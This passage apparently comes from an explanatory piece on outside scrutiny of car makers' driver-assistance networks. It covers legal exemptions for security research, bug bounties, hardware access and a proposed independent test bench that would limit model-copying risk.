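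Legal protection allows researchers to work without the manufacturer's permission. American copyright law generally forbids breaking digital locks, but an exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, including cars. The exemption has to be renewed every three years, doesn't protect researchers from other laws, and doesn't help them get past a chip whose defences work.

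Bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report security flaws, give researchers a reason to tell the manufacturer first. Tesla runs such a programme, but researchers still need access to the hardware. *Setting Up Tesla Model 3's Computer For Bug Hunting* (Posch, 2026) describes how David Schütz, who had no Tesla, got a Model 3 computer running on a desk with parts from crashed cars. A bounty suits a flaw that somebody can demonstrate once, such as a stolen key. It is less suited to measuring how often a network misses lorries at night, which takes thousands of images and may produce no single flaw to report.

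A secure test bench would suit that job better. Researchers would send their own images to a computer running the production network, and an independent laboratory would return the results without releasing the weights. If the network detected the car transporter in each of 300 representative pictures that its developers had never seen, researchers could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of car transporters in such pictures. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests after each update.

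Someone could use the bench to copy the network, because anyone who receives enough of the network's detections can train a substitute on them. The laboratory could limit the number of images and report only aggregate results, such as the share of lorries missed at each distance. Researchers who needed to see individual failures could do so on site. Outsiders would learn less than the Berlin team did by breaking into a computer, but the bench would keep working after manufacturers fix the flaws that allowed the break-in.
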